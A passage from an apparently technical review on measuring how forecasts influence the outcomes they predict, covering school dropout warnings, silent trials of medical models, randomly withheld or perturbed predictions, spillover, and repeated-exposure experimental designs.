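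When the first model was a fixed linear function, the analysis failed as the theory predicts. It attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, with a weight of 1 + α instead of α, and did worse under the new model than an analysis that ignored forecasts. The analysis became as accurate as one fitted to data from the new model itself when the researchers made any one of three changes to the first model: adding noise to its forecasts, giving it squared terms, or rounding its forecasts to four values. Even small amounts of noise were enough. With 5,000 records, though, the errors grew as the new model's forecasts moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a model gradually.

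They also tried an analysis that assumed the wrong form for the relation between features and outcomes. Including the forecasts still improved it in most cases, but made it slightly worse when the true influence was very weak, probably because the analysis counted the forecasts' accuracy as influence. This error matters especially to an analyst who wants to know whether a good record reflects foresight.

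In the main experiments, the researchers chose how predictions would influence outcomes so that the conditions of their theorems were met. The results therefore support the method where those conditions hold, but provide no evidence of how often real forecasts meet them.

### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin gave its schools a forecast of each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the threshold method to find out whether these warnings helped. The system labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk by comparing the forecast, plus or minus a margin of about 0.03, with a cut-off of 0.785. A pupil with a forecast of 0.75 was therefore high-risk and one with 0.76 only moderate, although the two had almost the same prospects. State guidance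 told schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, so a successful warning would make a pupil more likely to finish on time than the forecast implied.

Comparing pupils just on either side of a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side, using only pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the lines where they met it:

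| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The high-risk label may have helped a great deal or not at all. The study began with about 215,000 pupils, but its first comparison included fewer than 1% of them, because it was limited to pupils near the upper cut-off in districts that used the system. About 11% of pupils received the high-risk label, and roughly 70% of those graduated on time. If the state had hidden a random half of these labels, the confidence interval would have extended only a little over one percentage point on either side of the estimate.

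Even a precise estimate would have covered only part of the system's influence. It would have applied only to pupils near the cut-off, leaving out those with a forecast of, say, 0.4, who may have needed help most. Schools could also see the forecast itself, which hardly changes at the cut-off, so the comparison misses any effect of the number. Perdomo and colleagues tested for such effects by checking whether the forecasts improved predictions of graduation that already used all the pupils' other features, but the test was also inconclusive.

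The forecasts' calibration also cannot show whether the warnings worked. White pupils whose forecast chance of graduating was about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Successful warnings would produce a gap like this, but so would a model that was too pessimistic from the start.

Records did allow the researchers to follow pupils for much longer than most trials do. A one-year trial, for example, is too short to measure whether a 13-year-old will graduate. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, randomly assigning about half the schools to use a similar system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, and the other measured outcomes had not changed.

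### Using the history of a digital platform

A platform that recommends videos adjusts its recommendations to what each person has watched, so the analyst again has trouble separating the person's tastes from the platform's influence. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show how changes over time can help. They model a viewer's consumption x and the platform's action u in week t as

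x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}),

where ξ is a shock from outside, such as a news event, and f, g, h and r are unknown functions. Here g is the influence of the platform's recommendations on what people watch next.

Two viewers might each have watched five hours of cooking videos last week, although one had watched ten hours the week before because of a televised contest. The platform carries over part of its earlier recommendations, so it still offers that viewer more cooking videos. If that viewer watches more of them next week than the other does, then under the model the difference is due to the recommendations, since both watched the same amount last week. Cheng and colleagues prove that two consecutive shocks are enough to identify the effect. The earlier shock makes the recommendations differ, and the later one lets viewers with different histories have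 the same recent consumption. One shock is not enough in general, although it can be if all the relations are linear and the analyst has records from more weeks.

The method fails if the platform's choice depends only on last week's viewing, because the two viewers would then receive the same recommendations. It also assumes that the contest affects next week's viewing only through last week's viewing and recommendations. If the contest gave the viewer a lasting interest in cooking that last week's five hours do not reflect, the analyst will wrongly attribute the resulting viewing to the platform.

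In a simulation with 2,000 users and four topics, Cheng and colleagues estimated the average rating one user would give if the platform recommended a particular topic. Their estimate was 4.74, and the true value was 4.76. This analysis used only the latest step in the user's history, although the simulated users reacted to their last three recommendations. When the researchers included all three steps, they could not calculate an estimate because some combinations of history and recommendation never occurred in the 751 rounds. Including more of a person's history makes it harder to find comparable cases that the platform treated differently.

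### Recording what people do with a forecast

All these methods compare cases that received different forecasts. Boeken and colleagues instead compare a period when a system is in use with one when it is not. They prove that, without an experiment or further assumptions, an analyst cannot determine average outcomes in one period from the records of the other. They propose measuring, in both periods, a set of variables called a *domain pivot* that accounts for the system's whole effect. Once an analyst knows the values of these variables, knowing whether the system was in use does not improve a prediction of the outcome.

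Suppose a hospital wants to know whether using a model that forecasts falls would prevent some of them, and the forecasts affect falls only by prompting nurses to supervise patients. In the hospital's old records, nurses supervised 20% of patients of a certain kind. Of the supervised patients, 10% fell, and of the others, 35% fell, so the overall rate was 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30%. During a short pilot of the model, nurses supervise 80% of such patients. The expected rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%, so the hospital can estimate an issuing effect of −15 points before counting any falls in the pilot. This is especially useful when outcomes take years to appear.

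The estimate is wrong if the forecast also affects falls in another way, for example by leading nurses to keep patients in bed. It is also wrong if nurses chose the frailest patients for supervision and the records do not include frailty. Supervision would then look less effective than it is, because the supervised patients were more likely to fall to begin with.

Wisconsin could not have used this method. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the warning system ran from 2012 to 2023, but that the state never systematically recorded what schools did in response to the warnings.

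### Monitoring a medical model with and without randomization

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary records with experimental data for a different purpose, to detect when a model has become unreliable. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by booking an early follow-up appointment, and if that prevents the patient's return, an accurate warning looks wrong.

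One remedy is to assign appointments at random, with known probabilities, and weight the results. A patient who had a 25% chance of an appointment and received one counts as four patients, representing themselves and three similar patients who did not. This design can establish how accurate the forecasts are for each kind of care. Measuring the model's overall effect on patients takes a different experiment, because this one randomizes care and not the display of forecasts.

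With ordinary records, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from doctors' past choices, which requires two assumptions. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of each kind of care (*positivity*), and no unrecorded factor may affect both the doctor's choice and the outcome (*exchangeability*). Positivity is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, because doctors who trust it will treat nearly all high-risk patients the same way.

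Feng and colleagues ran 12 versions of a simulation in which a model suddenly became less reliable after 500 patients, and compared how soon different monitoring methods raised an alarm. A method that ignored doctors' reactions was the fastest when the problem affected all patients, but sometimes among the slowest when it affected only some. Randomization led to earlier alarms when the forecasts had become wrong for patients with appointments, who were uncommon in ordinary care. Ordinary records worked better when the forecasts had become wrong for patients without appointments, because those records contained more such patients.

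Of the methods that corrected for doctors' reactions, the most powerful checked whether forecasts were more extreme than the actual risk. It needs exchangeability but not positivity, and it performed about equally well with both kinds of data. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably use this method with ordinary records. However, the simulated doctors based their choices only on recorded information, so exchangeability was true by design. A real doctor may book an appointment for reasons missing from the records, such as a patient seeming confused or living alone, and the simulation did not test how far this would distort the monitoring results.

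### Deciding between records and a random draw

Researchers who rely on records should first explain why similar cases received different forecasts. A logged random error, a cut-off or a model update can be a good explanation, because none of them depends on how the individual case was going to turn out. It is a bad explanation that an officer looked at the forecast because the applicant seemed unreliable, since that impression may be related to the outcome. If the forecasts differed because the features differed, there are no similar cases to compare, and any estimate depends on assumptions about how the features relate to the outcome that the records cannot confirm.

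The variation also has to match the effect being measured. Noise and cut-offs reveal only value effects, because everyone in the records saw some forecast. Measuring the issuing effect or the accuracy gap requires cases in which nobody saw one. A bank may have such cases in its files from before it introduced the model. It can run the model on those old loans, excluding any used for training, and treat the results as silent predictions. Comparing them with later loans relies on the assumption that borrowers and the economy stayed the same.

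Records have an advantage over randomizing individual forecasts when people influence one another. Suppose a person's outcome depends on their own forecast with a weight of 0.5 and on their neighbours' average forecast with a weight of 0.2. Changing one person's forecast measures only the 0.5. If neighbours always receive the same forecast, records from a model that covers everyone give the combined weight of 0.7, provided they meet one of the conditions for identifiability. A bank that plans to replace the model for all its customers needs the combined weight.

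Sometimes the analyst needs deliberate variation even to calculate a margin of error. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for models that an organisation keeps retraining. The width of the interval depends on how strongly people respond to a change in the model, which the researchers estimate by running slightly altered versions, for example by setting slightly different prices in different local markets.

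If the bank raises interest rates when a borrower's forecast reaches 15% and wants to know whether to move that cut-off slightly, its existing loans near 15% may be enough, provided there are thousands of them. If it wants to know how many defaults the model causes among borrowers with a forecast of 20%, or how much of the model's accuracy comes from the forecasts' influence on outcomes, it should withhold forecasts at random unless it has comparable loans made without forecasts.

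## Choosing between hiding, altering and randomly assigning predictions

An experimenter who withholds predictions at random takes five steps, and their order matters:

1. Compute a prediction for every case in the experiment.
2. Record it with a time stamp and the version of the model that made it.
3. Make the random draw that puts the case in the shown arm or the withheld arm.
4. Show the prediction or hide it, depending on the draw.
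5. Collect the outcome in the same way, and after the same length of time, in both arms.

Randomly withholding predictions measures the issuing effect and the accuracy gap of the present model. To predict the effect of a different model, the experimenter has to vary the predictions people see, either by adding a small error to each one or by drawing the whole prediction at random.

### Recording the prediction before the draw

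Computing predictions is useful even when nobody will see them. The college in the online course example could find the effect of its advice only by comparing the two arms separately for "yes" students and "no" students. Without silent predictions, it could not have identified these groups in the withheld arm or measured the adviser's accuracy there.

Producing the missing predictions afterwards is risky. The student's file may have changed, the developer may have replaced the model, and an AI adviser may give a different answer when asked again. A human forecaster may already have heard the result.

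The experimenter records each prediction before randomly choosing whether to show it, because forecasters who know which predictions people will see may take more care over those, or shade them to please the reader. The accuracy gap between the arms would then include a difference in effort. Choosing first can also cause cases to go missing. A loan officer who learns that a difficult application is in the withheld arm before the model has run might send it back for more documents, hoping to get a forecast next time. The withheld arm would then lose its difficult applications, and the arms would no longer be comparable. If the prediction is already on file, the experimenter can follow up every case, whatever the officer does next.

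The last step is easy to get wrong when the people who read the prediction also determine the recorded outcome. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually needed surgery for it. This was reasonable while the doctors could not see the forecasts. If they could, a high forecast might make them more willing to operate, and each extra operation would count as a correct prediction even if the kidney would have recovered by itself. An experiment would correctly show that the forecasts caused more surgery, but not whether they had identified more obstructed kidneys. To find that out, the hospital would need a separate test of obstruction, read by someone who does not know which arm the child is in.

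### Hiding every prediction first

Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which they hide all of a model's predictions and compare them with what happens. Kwong and colleagues ran one at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020. Doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the forecasts. The model's AUC had been 0.90 on older data, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance.

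The main cause was the file format, although the new patients were also younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The researchers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them raised the AUC to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model on both datasets, its AUC was about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

The doctors had not seen any forecasts, so their reactions cannot explain any of the fall from 0.90 to 0.50. An analyst who compared accuracy in a period with visible forecasts and a later period with hidden ones could easily have thought such a fall happened because the forecasts no longer influenced outcomes. To avoid this mistake, an experiment has to run the visible and hidden arms at the same time.

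A silent trial also finds technical faults before they can harm anyone. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on guidance for silent trials, would like them to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. But clinicians don't see the predictions in a silent trial. As *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, such a trial can test a model's accuracy on new cases but cannot directly establish whether the model saves pathologists time. It is best used as a test run before the hospital starts showing a random half of the predictions.

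### What people see when the prediction is hidden

The experimenter also has to decide what to show in place of a hidden prediction. A blank is simplest, but people may read something into it. If a bank's software normally leaves the forecast blank when an applicant has no credit history, loan officers will take a blank as a warning. A patient who sees an empty box where other patients see a risk score may suspect the doctor is hiding bad news. The experiment would then compare the forecast with an unintended message instead of with no forecast.

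To keep readers from inferring anything about a case from a blank forecast, researchers can tell everyone beforehand that a computer hides half of the forecasts at random. They can also remove the forecast box altogether, which works if readers do not expect a forecast.

Alerts are harder to withhold because staff learn to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. Suppose 30% of a group of hospital patients fall when the ward has no warning system, and 10% fall when nurses receive an alert. If the experimenter suppresses half of the alerts without telling the nurses, they may watch those patients less closely, and 35% may fall. The experimenter would conclude that alerts prevent 25 falls per hundred patients, although introducing the system prevents only 20. Withholding the alerts would also have put these patients at greater risk than having no system. Nurses therefore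 need to know that a patient without an alert may still be at risk.

The withheld arm often gets the usual service instead, such as an older risk score or the doctor's own estimate. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to replace the old score with the new one. However, the old score may also influence outcomes, so the new model's accuracy in the withheld arm would not be a reliable measure of how well it predicts outcomes that no forecast has affected.

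A neutral message helps to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of being contacted at all. Imagine that a bank divides borrowers at random into three groups:

| What the borrower receives | Default rate |
|---|---|
| No letter | 12% |
| A letter about managing debt, with no forecast | 10% |
| The same letter with a forecast | 15% |

Contact alone reduces defaults by two points, while adding the forecast raises them by five. A bank that compared only sending no letter with sending the forecast letter would find an increase of three points and underestimate the harm done by the forecast. The neutral letter must not imply a forecast, as a sentence such as "most customers like you repay in full" would.

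The experimenter can also delay the prediction, for example by giving students in the withheld arm their forecasts at the end of the course. This may make the experiment more acceptable, since everyone gets the forecast eventually. The comparison is valid only for outcomes until the forecasts are released. If students use the forecasts to choose their next course, the experiment cannot measure the effect on that choice.

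In some systems, nothing sensible can replace a withheld prediction. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) considered switching off a search engine's model for some cases, but other software depended on its output and it was unclear what the system should do without it. They decided to alter the predictions instead.

### Adding a small error

The search engine's problem was that a model's predictions could influence its later ones. If a model classifies a web page as news, the search engine may display the page more prominently. More people then click on it, and the clicks lead the model to score it as even more newsworthy.

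Wager and colleagues add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then test whether the next prediction for the same page is higher when the added number was higher. As with the noise added to loan forecasts in the previous section, any such relationship must be due to the prediction's influence.

The experimenter should record both the original prediction and the altered one. The original explains much of the variation in outcomes, so subtracting the outcome expected given that prediction makes the effect of the added error easier to detect. If the harm from an error depends mainly on how large it could be, Wager and colleagues suggest randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount. For example, a bank whose model forecasts 20% might display either 18% or 22%, which limits the error to two percentage points.

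A test of the method used about 100,000 records from a real system, with artificial influence added. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a forecast of 50% to about 52.5%. The analysis recovered the general shape of the added influence, even though it did not have the simple additive form that the method assumes. The test did not establish whether the system had any influence of its own.

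Adding larger errors to predictions makes their influence easier to measure but the forecasts less useful. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes a simulated year of weekly predictions in which the forecaster uses the added errors to estimate the influence and correct for it. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions started out about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones and soon improved. When it was 1.3, the predictions started out poor, and the later gain in stability did not make up for it.

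Adding errors to predictions cannot replace withholding some of them, because "no prediction" is not a point on the prediction scale. Suppose that borrowers default at a rate of 19% when the bank displays a forecast of 15%, and 21% when it displays 25%. Each extra point on the forecast adds 0.2 points to the default rate, so extending this line to a forecast of 0% gives a default rate of 16%. But the same borrowers might default at a rate of 12% if nobody saw a forecast, because a forecast of 0% is itself a strong claim about a borrower. Wager and colleagues met this problem when their analysis could determine only differences between the effects of published values, and they arbitrarily set the average effect to zero.

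### Showing one of two credible forecasts

Deliberately making some people's forecasts worse may be unacceptable when much depends on them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by using two models of similar accuracy that often disagreed. They worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions round. Each model gave applicants a score from 1 to 10 predicting whether the university would admit them. One model was trained on one earlier year of admissions and the other on two.

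The researchers computed both scores for every applicant before the admissions officers began their review, then randomly chose which one the officers would see. The officers did not know which model a score came from. For 73% of applicants, the two models gave different scores, two points apart on average, so the random choice determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score.

Here the people who read the forecast also decide the outcome, so the forecast has a direct way to influence it. Yet showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one point. But even a one-point increase would raise the chances of the applicants on whom the models disagreed by a quarter, because the university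 admitted only about 4% of them.

The experiment also leaves open why the scores had so little effect. The officers may have paid little attention to them, or may have relied on them but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Because every application came with a score, the results cannot show what would have happened without one. The design also did not fully remove the ethical difficulty. No applicant received a score from a model known to be worse, but the researchers acknowledge that some received a lower score than the other model would have given them.

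### Drawing the whole prediction at random

The most informative design draws each displayed prediction at random from all possible values, regardless of the model's output. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this identifies the effect of displaying any value for any kind of case, including values far from the model's own.

One experiment can assess many models. Suppose a college gives each of 10,000 students a "yes" or "no" forecast by coin toss. About 5,000 of them will by chance receive the forecast that a new model would have given them, and their results are a fair sample of what would happen if the college used that model. The college can assess a second model with the same data. With ten possible forecasts instead of two, only about 1,000 students would match each model, so the college would need a larger experiment.

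If some predictions were more likely to be assigned than others, the analyst has to weight the results. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, which multiplies each outcome by the new system's probability of making the choice that led to it, divided by the old system's probability of making that choice. The estimate is correct on average when the old system's probabilities are known, but it becomes imprecise if the two systems usually choose differently.

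Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, prove a more general result about randomly assigned predictions. With enough data from such predictions, a learner can build a single model of how cases respond and use it to derive nearly the best rule for each of many goals. One goal might be to forecast course completion accurately, and another to get as many students as possible to complete. The proof assumes that predictions do not change who takes the course, but it allows them to affect students' results in any way. The data required grows with the number of possible predictions, but only slowly with the number of goals.

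Many randomly assigned predictions will be false, and these can do harm. A strong student may be told that she will probably fail, and a doctor may withhold treatment because of a number that has nothing to do with the patient. Readers may also notice the errors. A loan officer who sees a 2% risk of default next to an obviously insolvent applicant will stop trusting the forecasts, and the experiment will then underestimate the influence of a credible model. Random assignment is therefore best suited to settings where errors do little harm, such as recommending films.

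If the random draw can produce a blank or the model's real forecast as well as other values, the experiment can measure both the issuing effect and the value effect. For instance, a bank could leave a third of its forecasts unchanged, hide a third, and move a third up or down by two points.

### A test that uses coin-toss predictions

In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl proposed a test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, in which a computer randomly makes each prediction "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The experimenter records the outcomes in a two-by-two table and uses a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, to compare how often the event happened after each prediction. If a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the experimenter concludes that predictions affect outcomes. The test needs no trained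 model, so an organisation can run it while still collecting data, before deciding whether to build one.

They examined three assumptions about how predictions might influence outcomes. The simplest is that the outcome depends only on the prediction. For example, a student of any ability might have a 60% chance of completing the course after a "yes" and a 40% chance after a "no". The second is that the prediction acts like a small change in the person's features. A "no" might have the same effect as slightly lower grades, which would change the result only for students who were close to the line between finishing and dropping out.

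The third assumption is that only wrong predictions do harm. Suppose a patient would survive with treatment. If the prediction is "will survive", the patient gets the treatment and lives, but if it is a false "will die", the patient is less likely to survive. An accurate model therefore has little influence, because it seldom makes the harmful mistake. Coin-toss predictions are wrong half the time, so their influence is much easier to detect, but using them with real patients would be indefensible.

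In simulations, ten cases per prediction were enough to detect very large effects, but 10,000 were too few to detect very small ones. Detection was harder when nearly all cases had the same outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive formulas for the number of cases required.

Gower-Winter and Krempl applied their test to real data from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. Saito and colleagues had published the data from a seven-day experiment in November 2019, in which the shop displayed randomly chosen items in three positions on the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated an item's position as the "prediction" and a click on it as the outcome. Because their test requires two values, they dropped the centre position and compared left with right. They found a difference for men's fashion (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87).

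The effect for men's fashion was tiny, roughly six clicks per 10,000 recommendations. To find out how much data the test needs, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of each size and counted how often it reported an effect:

| Recommendations in the sample | Men's fashion | Women's fashion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

With 1,000 recommendations, the test reported an effect in men's fashion about as often as it would by chance if there were no effect. Even with 100,000, it missed the effect nearly half the time. Discarding most of the unclicked recommendations, so that clicks and non-clicks were equally common, raised the detection rate for samples of 1,000 to 23.4%. Clicks are rare, but Gower-Winter and Krempl understate their rate as about 0.05%. Saito and colleagues report 0.51% for men's items and 0.48% for women's.

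These samples all came from the same week of records, so they do not provide independent confirmation. If the difference in men's fashion arose by chance, the large samples would still reproduce it. The figures for women's fashion are false-alarm rates only if position had no effect there, and a p-value of 0.87 does not prove that.

An item's position is also only a stand-in for a prediction. Placing a shirt on the left is not a prediction that the shopper will or won't click on it, so the placement cannot be right or wrong, and its effect cannot be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Any effect may arise because shoppers notice one side of the page more. Gower-Winter and Krempl used these records because they knew of no dataset made to study how predictions influence outcomes, and the shop had at least randomized and recorded its choices. The case study shows that the test can run on commercial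 data, but it provides no evidence about how people react to forecasts.

### Predictions that change which cases arrive

Sometimes a prediction affects future cases more than the one it was about. If a spam filter lets a certain kind of message through, spammers will send more of that kind. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed an earlier method, checkerboard detection, for data streams where this happens.

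The method divides cases into bands by one feature, such as the length of a message. For a fixed period, say 1,000 messages, the filter labels all short messages "spam" and all long ones "genuine", whatever they contain. It swaps the labels for the next 1,000 and keeps alternating. A chart of the labels by length and time looks like a checkerboard. The analyst compares the first and last 100 messages of each period to see whether the share with correct labels has risen or fallen. If the change consistently follows the labels as they swap, the labels probably caused it.

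Alternation helps separate the filter's influence from other changes. In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, sudden outside shifts did little damage unless they came more often than the labels swapped. A gradual shift can still mislead the method if a cluster of cases moves from one band to another within a period. The labels also swap on a fixed timetable instead of at random, so an outside cycle that matches the timetable could be mistaken for the filter's influence.

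The method usually detected strong influence and often missed weak influence. When there was no influence, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low, although they had set the threshold of each test at 1%. They also added artificial influence to three real datasets. The method detected it almost perfectly in the water quality and loan application data, except when it was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent.

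Nobody had tried the method on a live system when the paper appeared, and using it would require misclassifying some cases on purpose. A bank, for example, would have to let some suspicious payments through and block some legitimate ones. It would learn whether its predictions change the mix of later payments, but not how showing a prediction affects the payment it is about.

### Comparing the designs

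An experimenter who wants to know whether to use a model, or how much of its track record is due to its predictions influencing outcomes, should withhold the predictions. Altering them is worthwhile when the experimenter wants to learn about a new model, and the alterations should be no larger than that requires.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes | Harm a wrong prediction could do |
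|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy when nobody sees the predictions | The predictions stay hidden from everyone who could act on them | None, because nobody acts on it |
| Random withholding | Issuing effect and accuracy gap of the present model | A hidden prediction sends no message of its own, and showing one prediction does not affect other cases | The model's ordinary errors affect the shown arm; the withheld arm loses the benefit of correct advice |
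| Small random errors | Value effects close to the present forecasts | Showing one prediction does not affect other cases | Slightly more than the model's ordinary errors, up to a limit the experimenter sets |
| Random choice between two models | Average effect of the higher score where the models disagree | The models are about equally accurate, and one case's score does not affect another | Some people appear with a less favourable score than the other model would give |
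| Fully random predictions | Value effects over the whole range, and results under any new model | Readers trust the predictions as they would trust a real model's, and one case's prediction does not affect another | Potentially severe, since someone may lose a loan or a treatment because of a coin toss |
| Checkerboard detection | Whether predictions change the mix of later cases | Influence builds up within each period, and no outside change follows the same timetable | Potentially severe, since the system misclassifies whole groups of cases on purpose |

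## Choosing the unit of randomization when people learn, talk or share a public forecast

Showing a prediction for one case often affects other cases, which violates an assumption of random withholding. A doctor who has seen a hundred risk scores knows which kinds of patient score high, and will judge the next patient differently even without a score. Students who receive a forecast discuss it with friends who did not.

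Spillover is the effect of a shown prediction on cases whose own prediction was withheld. Adding cases does not remove it, but an experimenter can often contain it by changing the unit of randomization. This unit is whatever the random draw assigns to an arm: a case, a person, a household, a decision-maker, a region or a period.

### How spillover distorts the comparison

In the hospital example, patients have a forecast 30% risk of falling, which is correct if nurses never see any forecasts. Suppose this time that 18% fall when nurses see every forecast, so adopting the model prevents 12 falls per hundred patients. The hospital tests the model by hiding a random half of the forecasts. From the visible half, nurses learn that patients on a certain sleeping pill are at risk, and they start watching everyone on that pill more closely.

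| Situation | Patients who fall | Brier score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No nurse sees any forecasts | 30% | 0.210 |
| Forecast hidden, but nurses see other patients' forecasts | 24% | 0.186 |
| Forecast shown | 18% | 0.162 |

Comparing the last two rows gives an estimated effect of six points, half the true one. The accuracy gap also halves, from 0.048 to 0.024. The silent predictions now look six points too high, although the model correctly predicted what would happen if nobody saw its forecasts.

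Competition for scarce help has the opposite effect. Suppose 30% of patients fall when a small team of physiotherapists divides its time evenly. If the team sees forecasts for half the patients and gives them all its time, 20% of those patients and 40% of the others may fall. Researchers would then conclude that forecasts prevent 20 falls per hundred patients. But if the team saw forecasts for everyone, and everyone had the same risk, it would again divide its time evenly and 30% would fall.

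A forecast can change the outcome equally in both arms, and comparing them then misses the effect. If a traffic app tells half the drivers that crossing a bridge will take 40 minutes, enough of them may choose another road to cut the crossing to 30 minutes for everyone. The forecast is then ten minutes off in both arms, so the accuracy gap is zero even though the forecast caused the error.

### Four effects of seeing predictions repeatedly

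A doctor may react differently to a model's first recommendation than to its hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these reactions. Let Y_t(past, now) be the average outcome of a decision-maker's t-th case. "Past" indicates whether they saw the model's recommendation in all earlier cases or in none, and "now" is 1 if they see it in this case and 0 if not.

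Suppose doctors who have never seen a recommendation diagnose 70% of patients correctly at their hundredth case. Doctors who see one for the first time get 78% right. Those who have always seen recommendations get 74% right with one and 65% when they suddenly have to work without one.

| Effect | Formula | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τ_t = Y_t(all, 1) − Y_t(none, 0) | Using the model throughout and never using it | +4 points |
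| Immediate | δ_t = Y_t(none, 1) − Y_t(none, 0) | The first recommendation and none | +8 points |
| Habituation | Δ_t = Y_t(all, 1) − Y_t(none, 1) | An accustomed reader and a new one | −4 points |
| Skilling | λ_t = Y_t(all, 0) − Y_t(none, 0) | Losing the model and never having had it | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital needs to know the global effect before adopting the model, but it needs the separate effects to choose a remedy. If the first recommendations do harm that goes away as doctors gain experience, doctors should practise before they use the model on patients. If an initial benefit fades, as it does here, doctors may have come to trust the model too much or to ignore it. The results are consistent with either explanation, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors as well.

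A negative skilling effect means that doctors have lost some of their own ability. Hiding a few recommendations from doctors who have long relied on them therefore overstates the benefit of having introduced the model. That comparison gives 74% − 65% = 9 points, more than twice the true benefit.

A global effect may be small because the recommendations are poor or because people seldom follow them. To find out which, Wang and Baiocchi divide the global effect by the increase in how often decisions match the recommendation. If the model raises agreement from 70% to 80% of cases, a four-point gain in correct decisions comes from the 10% of decisions that changed, which are correct 40 points more often than before. The calculation assumes that no doctor does the opposite of a recommendation out of defiance.

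### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design. It randomly assigns each decision-maker to see recommendations throughout, never see them, start seeing them partway through, or stop seeing them partway through. The starting and stopping times vary, so three periods give six possible paths. The last column gives the number of doctors, out of 200, on each path under the paper's formula for minimizing the worst-case error.

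| Path | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Shown | Shown | Shown | 37 |
| Never | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | 45 |
| Start in period 2 | Hidden | Shown | Shown | 32 |
| Start in period 3 | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | 37 |
| Stop in period 2 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden | 23 |
| Stop in period 3 | Shown | Shown | Hidden | 26 |

In period 3, the global effect is the difference between "always" and "never", and the immediate effect is the difference between "start in period 3" and "never". The habituation effect is the difference between "always" and "start in period 3", and the skilling effect is the difference between "stop in period 3" and "never".

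The double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely, because only 82 of the 200 doctors contribute to that estimate in period 3, and the share shrinks further as the experiment gets longer. An experimenter who wants only the global effect should assign every doctor to "always" or "never". The double wedge also assumes that doctors do not influence one another and that the model stays the same throughout, which is not true of a language model that adapts to its user.

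### What goes wrong when the draw is over single decisions

Many experimenters instead show or hide the recommendation separately for each decision. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias under three simple models of how people change.

With *automation bias*, people follow the model more as they see more of it. The probability that a decision agrees with the recommendation is

q + β_Z Z + β_S S Z,

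where q is the rate of agreement without the model, Z is 1 if the recommendation is visible, and S is a running average of how often earlier ones were. Suppose β_Z is 0.1, β_S is 0.2 and the model is right 80% of the time. When doctors see every recommendation, S approaches 1 and agreement rises by 30 points. In an experiment that hides half, S settles near 0.5 and agreement rises by only 20 points in the cases with a visible recommendation. Each point of extra agreement improves accuracy by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. The experiment therefore reports a gain of 12 points when full use of the model would bring 18.

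With *alert fatigue*, each wrong recommendation people see makes them less willing to follow the next. Hiding half the recommendations also hides half the mistakes, so the experiment overstates the model's benefit in full use. With *calibrated reliance*, people gradually learn when the model is right. They learn more slowly if they see only half its output, so the experiment understates the benefit.

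If p is the share of recommendations shown, μ is the model's accuracy and β is the strength of the change in behaviour, the bias after many decisions is:

| How behaviour changes | Bias in the measured effect | With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −6 points |
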